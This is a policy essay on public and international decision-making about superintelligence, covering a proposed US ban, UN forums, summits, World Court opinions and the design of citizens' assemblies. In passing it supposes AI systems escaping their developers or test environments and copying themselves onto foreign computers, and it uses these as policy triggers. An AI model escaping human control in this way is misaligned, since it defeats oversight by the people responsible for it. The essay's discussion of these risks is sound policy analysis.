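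The first definition is very broad. A system would only have to match humans at many tasks, rather than beat the best humans at nearly all of them, and the summary doesn't specify which humans. Today's best models write software, prove theorems and translate languages better than most people, so a prosecutor could argue that several companies are already breaking the law. Reason magazine made this objection in November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and that risk is serious when the sentence is 20 years.

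In September, Sanders had made a more general case for the bill, telling Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that "it doesn't take a genius" to want to slow AI down. Some employees of AI companies agree, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Speaking for himself, he called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course and welcomed a ban. Reason reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

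AI systems that direct their own research are probably a better place to start, because inspectors could look for them without first deciding whether a model is as clever as a person. The pause also needs an end date. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit experts whom AI companies pay extremely well, and the pause would last until it had hired them.

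Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress controlled by Republicans. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and they take over in January 2027. Every bill that hasn't passed by then expires, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. Democratic committee chairs could then give it its first official hearing. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Trump opposes a slowdown, so a full ban has little chance of becoming law before the 2028 presidential election. A narrower law is more plausible, particularly one that Republicans such as Hawley or Cruz helped to write.

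### Elections and ballot measures

Voters had some chance to weigh in that November. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, mostly on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Someone could have voted on all of these issues without considering whether anyone should build superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that opposition to data centres has united Sanders with Steve Bannon. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or water use, so a vote against one is weak evidence of how much extinction risk they would accept.

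An election also combines hundreds of issues into one choice. A voter who wants to ban superintelligence but disagrees with Sanders about taxes has to decide which matters more, and the result won't show which they chose. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI didn't seem to determine the outcome outside some local races and ballot measures.

Money affects which arguments voters hear. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. According to Transformer, the industry's groups did badly in November, while those that favoured safety rules did well. The spending may still have discouraged debate, because legislators who expect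 a rich group to fund an opponent have a reason to avoid the subject. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the hearings that chairs chose not to hold.

A ballot measure deals with one question at a time, so voters could use one to decide directly on superintelligence. The United States has no national referendum, but about half the states let citizens propose laws. In California, where several frontier developers are based, campaigners needed 546,651 valid signatures to put a new statute on the 2026 ballot. Collecting that many is expensive, but a company or a wealthy opponent of AI could easily afford it. No state seems to have held a vote on whether to build superintelligence.

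Such a vote would give the public a real decision, and months of campaigning could inform people who never watch a Senate hearing. But the campaigners would write the question, voters could answer only yes or no, and most would learn about the subject from advertisements. A ban in one state might also lead developers to move their research to another state or country.

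## International forums and the World Court

A developer can leave a state or country that bans its research, but it would have nowhere to go if every government adopted the same ban. Governments could negotiate such a ban in several forums. They have discussed losing control of AI in some of these forums, but have rarely discussed whether anyone should build superintelligence.

| Forum | Who speaks | Who decides | Was loss of control discussed? | What can the public do? |
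|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The experts, on the text of a report | Yes | Apply for membership when places open |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, academics, campaign groups | Nobody; two chairs write a summary | Mainly through the panel's report | Send written views; attend through an organisation |
| AI summits | Invited governments, companies and researchers | Governments, on a declaration that any of them can refuse to sign | Prominently in 2023, less since | Mostly watch |
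| US-China dialogue | Officials | The two governments | Neither side has published an agenda | Nothing |

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly, in which every member country has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and Secretary-General António Guterres nominated 40 people. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China have two each. Members serve as individuals and do not need UN officials to approve their findings. They elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

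The panel must report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without telling governments what to do, so it cannot recommend for or against a ban on superintelligence. The Assembly also restricted it to non-military matters. This is a serious gap, because a common argument for building superintelligence quickly is that a rival's military might get it first.

The panel published its first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026). It warns that the risk of losing control grows as people give AI agents more independence, that recursive self-improvement could make control harder, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. But it mentions superintelligence only in passing, as one of the things people have meant by "AI". The panel doesn't seem to discuss how likely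 extinction is or why experts disagree about it, although recording scientific disagreement is part of its job.

The co-chairs were blunter at the launch than in the report, whose wording 40 people had to agree on. In a United Nations press release (2026), Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa said the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high.

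The panel holds no public hearings and consults outside experts only informally. However, its members say they are ready to take on new tasks from governments, and they can publish short briefs between annual reports. Planned subjects include the environment and child safety. A campaigner who wants a brief on superintelligence could therefore ask a sympathetic government to request one before the first full report in 2027.

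### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The same UN resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments and others discuss AI but make no rules. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 of the UN's 193 members, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

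Outsiders had more of a say here than in most diplomacy. The organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the session. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that most kinds of contributor ranked safety first. Governments were the exception. They ranked capacity-building first, which means getting the computing power, data and skills to use AI and have some influence over it. That is understandable in countries with no frontier developer, but it makes those governments less likely to use their speaking time to discuss extinction.

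Governments also had more speaking time. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave them two hours of the opening high-level discussion and everyone else one. But other organisations could apply to co-chair the thematic sessions. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, helped lead the session on safe and secure AI. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), she argues that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists.

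Guterres gave safety and "red lines", meaning things no AI developer should ever do, as two of his four priorities, according to IISD. The US representative, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The session ended with a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, instead of a text negotiated by governments. CADE's list of the session's recurring themes includes unequal access to AI, human rights and child protection, but not superintelligence. Some people who discussed the session with Tanner and colleagues found it abstract, while others saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence how the world governs AI.

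Campaigners were more specific the next day, when 180 people met at the UN's Geneva headquarters. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records requests for red lines and for a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, but with less than four weeks left, they seem unlikely to do so.

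Interest among governments grew in September, when several world leaders used their UN speeches to call for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the speeches but wanted practical measures to follow.

The next session is in New York in May 2027, and it may be the last, since the Assembly has authorised none after it. The Stack reports signs that UN leaders will push for the session to start considering a treaty. According to the United Nations, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it. Anyone who wants superintelligence on the agenda should write to them early, because the themes for Geneva were fixed long before the delegates arrived.

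### The AI summits

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and this was the closest governments have come to putting the subject first. One discussion on the opening day was about losing control of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But only about 150 people were invited, and more than 100 campaign groups, trade unions and experts complained in an open letter that the summit had left out the people AI was most likely to affect.

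At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to say what level of risk would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. This is the closest any summit has come to a rule about what companies may build, but the companies set the levels themselves and nobody can enforce the promise.

Later hosts wanted to discuss other topics. France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. India's summit in February 2026 was about AI's impact. Guterres told delegates there that the message was "Less hype, less fear", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI*.

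Public involvement in the summits grew as discussion of extinction declined. More than 10,000 people took part in an online consultation before the Paris summit, and India held a very large exhibition alongside its own summit, but neither gave the public a vote on what governments signed.

The most durable result of the Bletchley summit is a series of scientific reports led by Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The experts had full discretion over its content. Loss of control is one of the risks it covers.

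AI company leaders get into international forums much more easily than ordinary citizens do. At the G7 summit of rich democracies in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a working lunch with heads of government. Tanner and colleagues call this unprecedented. No ordinary citizen has had an equivalent invitation, although some reformers want a global citizens' assembly to provide similar access.

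### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, which have nearly all the leading developers, could do more than the other 191 members of the UN combined. In May 2026 they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). After President Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents.

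The name is misleading because President Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", has renamed the whole technology "super intelligence", so the title covers a chatbot as much as a system that could outthink humanity. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's version of the same announcement, which says "AI Dialogue".

The U.S. and Chinese governments said they would exchange views on "risks and benefits", but neither has said whether that includes losing control of a superintelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody knows which incidents would be serious enough to use the new channel. An AI that escaped its developer and was copying itself onto foreign computers would be an obvious candidate.

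Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The public cannot take part in these talks. Outside experts can offer advice, as several did at a Washington event described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), and members of Congress can hold hearings on what an agreement should contain. Secrecy may help officials admit weaknesses to a rival, but two governments could also use it to decide how much risk everyone else has to live with, and other countries might learn of the decision only afterward, from a fact sheet.

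### How the World Court gives an advisory opinion

Countries outside those talks can also ask the International Court of Justice in The Hague, often called the World Court, what the law already requires. Its fifteen judges can settle a dispute between two countries only if both have accepted the Court's authority. China has never accepted it in general, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, so a country that feared American or Chinese AI probably could not sue.

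An advisory opinion is the Court's non-binding answer to a legal question, and it doesn't need the consent of the countries it concerns. The procedure has five steps:

1. **A UN body votes to ask.** The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about "any legal question". Some other UN bodies may ask only about matters within their own work. Neither a government acting alone nor a campaign group can ask.
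2. **The body words the question.** The Court can reinterpret a vague question, and it can decline to answer, but it has never refused on grounds of discretion alone.
3. **Governments file written statements.** The Court also invites international organisations that may have useful information. A campaign group can send in a paper, but it doesn't become part of the case. Governments may read it and use its arguments.
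4. **The judges hear speeches in public.** They can put questions to the speakers, but lawyers don't normally cross-examine witnesses as they would in a trial.
5. **The Court publishes its answer.** Judges who disagree publish their reasons.

The Court's advisory opinions are not binding, but governments find it awkward to deny a duty that the Court has said they have, and lawyers can cite the opinions in national courts. Speakers on a panel summarised by the UC Davis Journal of International Law & Policy noted that UN bodies have been asking for more of these opinions, on a wider range of subjects.

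### Nuclear weapons and the survival of a state

The Court has dealt once before with a technology that could destroy civilisation, nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s the World Court Project, an alliance of peace groups, persuaded two UN bodies to ask the Court whether using these weapons was legal. Supporters also gave the Court more than three million signed declarations against them.

In 1993 the World Health Organization was the first to ask the World Court whether using nuclear weapons would be legal. In July 1996 the judges refused to answer, by 11 votes to 3. They accepted that the organisation could deal with the health effects of a nuclear explosion, but said those effects would be the same whether or not the explosion was legal, so the question of legality was outside the organisation's work.

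The General Assembly had sent a similar question in December 1994. The Court could answer this one because the Assembly may ask about any legal question, and it did so on the same day. The judges found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but said they could not reach a definite conclusion about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", in which a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this part of the answer, and the president's casting vote decided it.

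That exception matters for AI, because a government could argue that it will not survive unless it builds superintelligence before its enemies do. The comparison is imperfect because the Court was considering the use of a weapon in war, whereas a developer could cause a disaster in peacetime while training a model. But the judges were unwilling to tell a state that it must accept its own destruction, and the Court would probably be just as reluctant now.

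The judges also agreed unanimously that countries must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and complete those negotiations, but thirty years later every nuclear power still has its weapons.

### How students took climate change to the Court

In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific decided to seek an opinion on climate change from the World Court. They wrote to Pacific governments, and Vanuatu, a country of about 300,000 people, took up the idea. Its diplomats spent years gathering support. When the General Assembly adopted the request in March 2023, more than 130 countries were sponsoring it and no country insisted on a vote.

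The request concerned countries' duties to protect the climate and the legal consequences of causing serious harm. The students' group could not file its own statement. Robb and Prasad note in *Both a ‘Global’ and an ‘International’ Court of Justice* that only representatives of states can address the Court. Governments got around this by including campaigners in their delegations, and the president of the students' group spoke to the judges for Vanuatu.

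In July 2025, the Court held unanimously that countries have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in doing so, even if they are outside the climate treaties. It added that a government can break the law by failing to regulate private companies. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, praises the opinion as diligent and well reasoned. UCLouvain's *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague* is more critical and calls the Court's approach ambitious but formalistic.

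### Could the Court consider superintelligence?

No government or campaign group appears to have proposed asking the Court about superintelligence. The General Assembly would be the right body to request an opinion, because the United States or China could veto a request in the Security Council. The Court might reject a request from a specialised agency, as it did the World Health Organization's. The International Telecommunication Union, for instance, runs a large annual AI summit, but the judges could say that the legality of superintelligence has little to do with telecommunications.

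The wording of the question would matter a great deal. If asked "Is it legal to build superintelligence?", the judges could reply that no treaty forbids it. A better question would follow the climate request, for example: "What must states do to prevent AI systems developed on their territory from escaping human control and causing serious harm in other countries?" The judges could answer that without deciding whether extinction is likely.

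The answer could rest on several existing duties:

- **Preventing harm across borders.** A country must take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't seriously damage others. Courts have mostly applied this to pollution and other environmental harm, so the judges would have to extend it to software.
- **Cooperation.** Countries might have to share information about dangerous incidents and negotiate in good faith.
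- **The right to life.** The main human rights treaty on the subject requires governments to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. The United States has joined it, but China has signed without ratifying.

The climate case came after countries had negotiated major climate treaties and broadly accepted the science. An AI case would lack both advantages. The UN panel could eventually provide a similar scientific basis for AI, but experts still disagree widely about the danger. Governments could still have a duty, since reasonable care applies to risks as well as certainties. But the disagreement would make it hard for the judges to say how much care is enough, and whether a government must stop a company or only inspect it.

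Getting a majority in the Assembly might be easier than it sounds. 117 countries approved the scientific panel over American objections, and most countries would share the risk of superintelligence without controlling any company that might build it. But many of them want access to American or Chinese AI, and might not vote for something that could put that access at risk.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Earlier requests give some idea of how long the Court might take:

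| Subject of the request | Time from request to opinion | Opinion due if the Assembly asked in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's wall in occupied territory | 7 months | October 2027 |
| Nuclear weapons | 19 months | October 2028 |
| Climate change | 28 months | July 2029 |

These figures leave out the students' campaign before the vote, which took almost four years. Several forecasters expect superintelligence before the later dates in the table. The Court also can't order anyone to pause while it considers an advisory question, so developers could finish building the system before the Court issues its opinion.

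Some lawyers object that judges who answer such requests have to make law that governments haven't agreed on. In 1996 the Japanese judge Shigeru Oda voted against answering the Assembly, partly because its members were so divided. 78 had voted for the request, 43 had voted against it, and 38 had abstained. The French judge, Gilbert Guillaume, wondered whether a request that came out of a campaign by pressure groups was really the Assembly's own. The majority replied that they were only stating existing law. That reply would be less convincing for superintelligence, because governments have agreed on almost nothing about it. Powerful countries would ignore an opinion that went well beyond what they accept, and developers could present a finding of no duty as permission.

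Even so, the written statements might be worth having. In the climate case, governments and international organisations filed 91 of them, and then 62 sets of comments on each other's arguments. A similar request about AI would put pressure on dozens of governments to say publicly, most of them for the first time, how dangerous they think superintelligence is and what they owe to people in other countries.

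## Running a citizens' assembly on superintelligence

A citizens' assembly can show how much danger from superintelligence citizens are willing to accept, which governments' statements to the World Court would not. It gives people chosen by lot enough time to hear the evidence and argue about it. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers around the world have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar events. A few of them have been about AI.

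### Three assemblies on AI

The first national assembly on AI in the United States met online in October 2023, according to the think tank Brookings. Its organiser describes it in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024). The Belgian government ran a panel in early 2024, and the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) published the results in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. In November 2025 EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland, described in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026).

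| | United States | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Time | Eight days online | Three weekends | Two weekends |
| Main subjects | Health records, face recognition, search histories, administrative data | Jobs, education, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world | The state's role, education, work, copyright, cybercrime |
| Result | Most members wanted agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is responsible for harm | Nine key messages | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a label for human-made work |

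None of the three made superintelligence or human extinction a topic. Before the Swiss assembly, the organisers surveyed 734 residents, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, while 59% were as concerned about job losses. But the members had four days to cover all of AI. They sorted their concerns into eight groups, kept five, and wrote proposals on matters such as retraining and copyright. They came closest to the subject in their preamble, where they called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself and used the motto "AI, good servant, bad master".

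Anyone who wants an assembly to discuss superintelligence will therefore have to ask about it directly.

### Getting a promise first

Before sending invitations, the organisers should get a body with some power over AI, ideally a parliament or government, to promise a public reply. The promise should come from more than one party, because an election could replace the people who made it. The Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies (2026) lists cross-party commitment among the conditions for a permanent deliberative body to succeed, along with independence from both parliament and government.

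A developer could also make the promise. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI acted as a "committed audience" for the public's views on AI risks, which committed it only to listen. Even if a developer promised to follow an assembly's recommendations, that promise would not bind its rivals.

Landemore and Tang want an assembly on the pace of AI that is independent of both developers and national governments. People in rival countries would trust such an assembly more easily, but its independence can make it harder to get a promise of a response, since no official would have to answer it.

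The sponsor should pay for the assembly but not run it, and no AI developer should help pay for it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab runs a public forum on AI agents with AI companies as partners. That is reasonable when the companies want to know how their products should behave, but it would be a bad arrangement for deciding whether those companies may build their next product.

### Wording the question

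Belgium asked its panel for a view on "the further evolution and development of artificial intelligence in Europe". *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026), by two researchers who watched the panel, objects that this wording took the development of AI for granted and so left out the question of whether it should happen at all.

A more neutral question would be, "Under what conditions, if any, should our country allow anyone to build AI that is better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks?" The words "if any" let members answer that nobody should. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies" to decide a similar question about personal data, which is whether a company may use people's data, for example to train an AI model, and on what conditions.

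Organisers can test a draft question by showing it to a campaigner for a ban and to someone who works for a developer. If either of them can predict the answer from the wording, the question needs more work.

### Drawing the lots

Organisers usually draw lots twice, first to choose thousands of addresses to invite, then to choose the members from the people who accept. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 177 were interested and available for all four days. Belgian organisers sent 16,200 letters and got 1,170 volunteers.

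The second draw has to correct for the kind of people who volunteer. In Switzerland, 44% of those who answered the survey had a degree, compared with 49% of the volunteers. The organisers based each volunteer's chance of selection on their age, sex, education and political position, to bring the final group closer to the population. Graduates made up 37.5% of the final group.

Other organisers set quotas. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin, where 42% of people are Democrats, 42% are Republicans and 16% are neither. The panel might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 others, and 30 to 36 people with a college degree. A computer program then randomly picks a panel that meets every quota, while keeping the volunteers' chances of selection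 as equal as possible.

For an assembly on superintelligence, the organisers should add a quota for how worried people are about AI. Otherwise the assembly may fill up with people who are either frightened or fascinated by it, even if ages and incomes are balanced. The organisers can ask about worry on the registration form and set the target from a survey of the general population. Belgium barred politicians and party employees from its panel. An assembly on superintelligence should also bar employees of AI developers and campaign groups, who can appear as witnesses instead.

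An open invitation is much cheaper, but it attracts people who already care. In late 2025, Project Save the World held five weekly discussions of AI risk among members who had signed up, according to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group seems to have seen the limits of this method. In Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations*, it calls for a global assembly whose members are chosen by lot.

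### How many people to invite

A small assembly can miss a minority view entirely. If a share p of the population holds a view, the chance that nobody in a random group of n people holds it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of people hold a view, the chance that a randomly selected assembly of 40 includes none of them is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With 100 members, the chance falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

| Size of group | Chance that nobody holds the view | Chance that exactly one person does |
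|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 5% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 150 | 0.05% | 0.4% |

The last column matters because the only person in a group who holds a view may prefer to keep quiet. In a group of 40, the chance that a view held by 5% of the population has at most one supporter is about 40%.

These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to take part. If people with the view are only half as likely to volunteer, they make up about 2.6% of volunteers, and the chance of missing them rises to 35% in a group of 40 and 7% in a group of 100. A quota helps only if the organisers thought to ask volunteers about that view.

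An assembly's size also affects how much outsiders can learn from its vote. If exactly half the population would support a ban after going through the same process, support in a random group of 40 would usually fall between 35% and 65%. In a group of 100, it would usually fall between 40% and 60%. A 55% majority in either group is therefore weak evidence of what the whole country would think.

About 100 members seems a sensible minimum for a question this important. More people would cost more and have less time to speak.

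### Replacing people who drop out

Dropouts can make a carefully selected assembly unrepresentative. Assos and colleagues found that in 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, young people, racial minorities, people with insecure housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. Many people withdraw days before the start or don't appear, when it is too late to recruit anyone else, so organisers need alternates ready.

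Organisers often choose alternates by guesswork. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. Their program simulates many possible sets of drop-outs and finds the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. For example, if eight young members each have a 25% chance of dropping out and twelve retired members each have a 5% chance, the organisers should expect to lose two young members and fewer than one retired member. Most of the alternates should therefore be young. On data from real assemblies, this method gave better representation with fewer alternates than the usual methods.

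Preventing drop-outs is better still. The Belgian organisers phoned everyone they had selected, paid them €320 each, and offered childcare, plus hotel rooms for those who lived far away. All 60 came to the first weekend and only three left later.

### Choosing witnesses who disagree

On most subjects, organisers look for experts who can explain what their field agrees on. Experts on superintelligence disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred or more, so the choice of witnesses could decide the result.

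An assembly can choose its witnesses by dividing the argument into steps: that AI could improve itself very quickly, that people could not control the result, and that losing control would lead to extinction. For each step, the assembly would hear the best available witness who accepts it and the best who doubts it. Campaigners and developers could each nominate witnesses, and a committee with members from both sides would have to approve the final list. This method is better than inviting equal numbers of optimists and pessimists, which is simple but may give a rare opinion as much time as a common one. It is also better than inviting them in proportion to expert opinion, which requires someone to decide who counts as an expert.

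The organisers should not average the witnesses' estimates. Suppose three witnesses put the chance of extinction at 25%, 1% and 0.01%. The ordinary average is 8.7%, but the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for numbers that differ this much, is 0.6%. If the organisers picked either figure, they would be making a choice that belongs to the members. It would be more useful to show members all three estimates as chances in 10,000 (2,500, 100 and 1) and let them ask why the witnesses disagree.

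The assembly needs to hear from employees of AI developers, who know things that nobody else does but also have salaries and shares to lose. Each should first declare any financial interest and say which subjects a confidentiality agreement prevents them from discussing. The same rule should apply to campaigners whose groups raise money by warning about AI. Petit and Oleart report that the organisers of a 2023 European Union panel on virtual worlds showed members a promotional film by the carmaker Renault without offering any critical view of it. Immediately after each company's presentation, assembly members should question someone from outside the company who has inspected its systems.

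### Secret evidence and new facts

Members could sign confidentiality agreements to see secret evidence, but then they could not fully explain their recommendations to the public. It would be better for the assembly to write specific questions, such as how often a company has lost control of an agent during testing, and have independent evaluators read the company's documents and answer in public. If the company refuses, a parliament that sponsors the assembly may be able to demand the documents itself, and the organisers can at least publish every question the company would not answer.

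The evidence will also change while the assembly sits. Almost two months passed between the Belgian panel's first and last weekends, long enough for several new models to appear. The Belgian organisers kept technical detail out of the discussions partly because it would soon be out of date. Leaving it out would be a mistake for an assembly on superintelligence, because members need to know roughly what current systems can do.

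Two experts who disagree could open each weekend with a short joint account of what has changed since the last one. Members can also word their recommendations so that they last. For example, "Stop training if outside evaluators find that a system can escape its test environment" will stay relevant longer than a rule about one product.

### Learning, discussion and fear

Members usually spend the first weekend learning. Both European assemblies began with how people felt about AI or already used it, then introduced experts. The Belgian panel also watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications in fields such as health, employment and defence. Demonstrations make an unfamiliar subject easier to grasp, but nobody can demonstrate superintelligence. An assembly that relied on them would see many of AI's present benefits and none of its possible future dangers. Films about killer robots would also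 be one-sided, because they would leave out the benefits.

Most of the discussion takes place in small groups, because few people can speak in a room of 100. A trained facilitator keeps one or two people from dominating, and the organisers change the groups regularly. Changing the groups is important for minority views, because at a table of eight there is a 66% chance that nobody holds a view held by 5% of people, even if several people at other tables do.

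An assembly on extinction will frighten some members, particularly those with young children. Fear can be a reasonable response to the evidence, so facilitators shouldn't try to talk people out of it. But frightened people may accept the first solution offered. The organisers can help by presenting the cases for and against the danger on the same day, and by leaving at least a night between the hardest session and any vote. Belgium provided a quiet room for people who needed to be alone. The organisers should also record why anyone leaves early, because if the most frightened members go home, those who remain will seem calmer than the public is.

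### Drafting and voting

The Swiss members wrote their proposals in five groups and then debated them as a full assembly. During the debate, someone edited the text on a large screen, so anyone could see whether the wording matched what they had agreed. In Belgium, members voted on each message separately, and the organisers published the reasons members gave for abstaining or voting against.

The final ballot should be secret and offer more than a yes or no. Members might rank four options: never allow superintelligence, allow it only after certain conditions are met, allow it with some restrictions, or leave developers free to decide. Each member could also write down the highest chance of extinction they would accept and the benefit they would want in return. The assembly should report the median acceptable chance, since one member who writes 50% could greatly raise the average. A minority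 that disagrees with the result should be able to publish its own statement. Pressure to agree would be harmful because a false consensus might persuade a government that the public is less divided than it is.

### The official reply

The best-known test of an official promise to act on an assembly's proposals was France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which President Macron set up in 2019. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, looked for fair ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into effect.

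The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three of them, including a lower speed limit on motorways. Ministers and parliament then weakened many others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but parliament's 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours. The promised referendum on putting climate protection into the constitution never took place, because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording.

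The members met again in early 2021 to grade the government's treatment of their proposals and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Estimates of how many proposals survived vary widely because ministers counted weakened measures as successes and many campaigners counted them as failures.

The convention did affect the law, which is more than most consultations achieve. But Macron had promised something he couldn't deliver, since a president can't stop parliament from amending a bill. A more modest promise would have been easier to enforce. The government could promise to say within three months whether it accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation, and why. The members should then meet again to question the responsible minister.

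Other assemblies have done better, at least according to the available records. In 2020 the OECD could find records of what happened afterwards for only 55 deliberative processes, and in about three-quarters of them the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. The true rate is probably lower, because officials have more reason to keep records of recommendations they accepted. Many of these processes also dealt with local matters such as planning, and a mayor can build a cycle lane much more easily than a government can stop a race between the world's richest companies.

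### Did the members change their minds?

Members of both European assemblies came to like AI more. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The Swiss members reported a more favourable view by the end. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, reports that deliberative polls can also increase optimism about AI. In these polls, a random sample answers the same questions before and after discussing a subject.

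People who hear about extinction may instead raise their estimates of the risk. After a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That audience had chosen to attend, and the event was much shorter than an assembly. Even so, the contrast suggests that people's views depend heavily on what the organisers present to them.

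Petit and Oleart think this is what happened in Belgium. The panel's reading and viewing list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division, alongside dystopian films and television. Few of the more than 40 experts came from outside universities, consultancies and business, and none represented trade unions or digital rights groups. After the early sessions, the organisers thought members were too critical of AI, so they changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the members' views. A moderator also interrupted a member who asked why a discussion of AI in war had left out Israel's use of it.

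Their account doesn't prove that the organisers caused the increase in trust. Members also spent three weekends learning about something unfamiliar, which can be reassuring in itself. But changing the witnesses because the organisers think members are reaching the wrong conclusion is a serious fault, whatever its effect.

A control group would help separate these causes. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll of 202 Americans in October 2025 on the kinds of rules in Colorado's AI law. The organisers compared them with 273 people who did not take part. The comparison shows whether participants changed their views because of the event or because of something in the news that month, but not whether the event was fair.

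Because superintelligence is so contested, the sponsor could hold two assemblies at once. Both would answer the same question, but one would have organisers acceptable to developers and the other would have organisers acceptable to their critics. If the assemblies reached similar conclusions, it would be hard to claim that anyone had steered them. If they disagreed, the public would know not to rely on either. Holding two would double the cost, but the total would still be tiny compared with what one developer spends on computing power.

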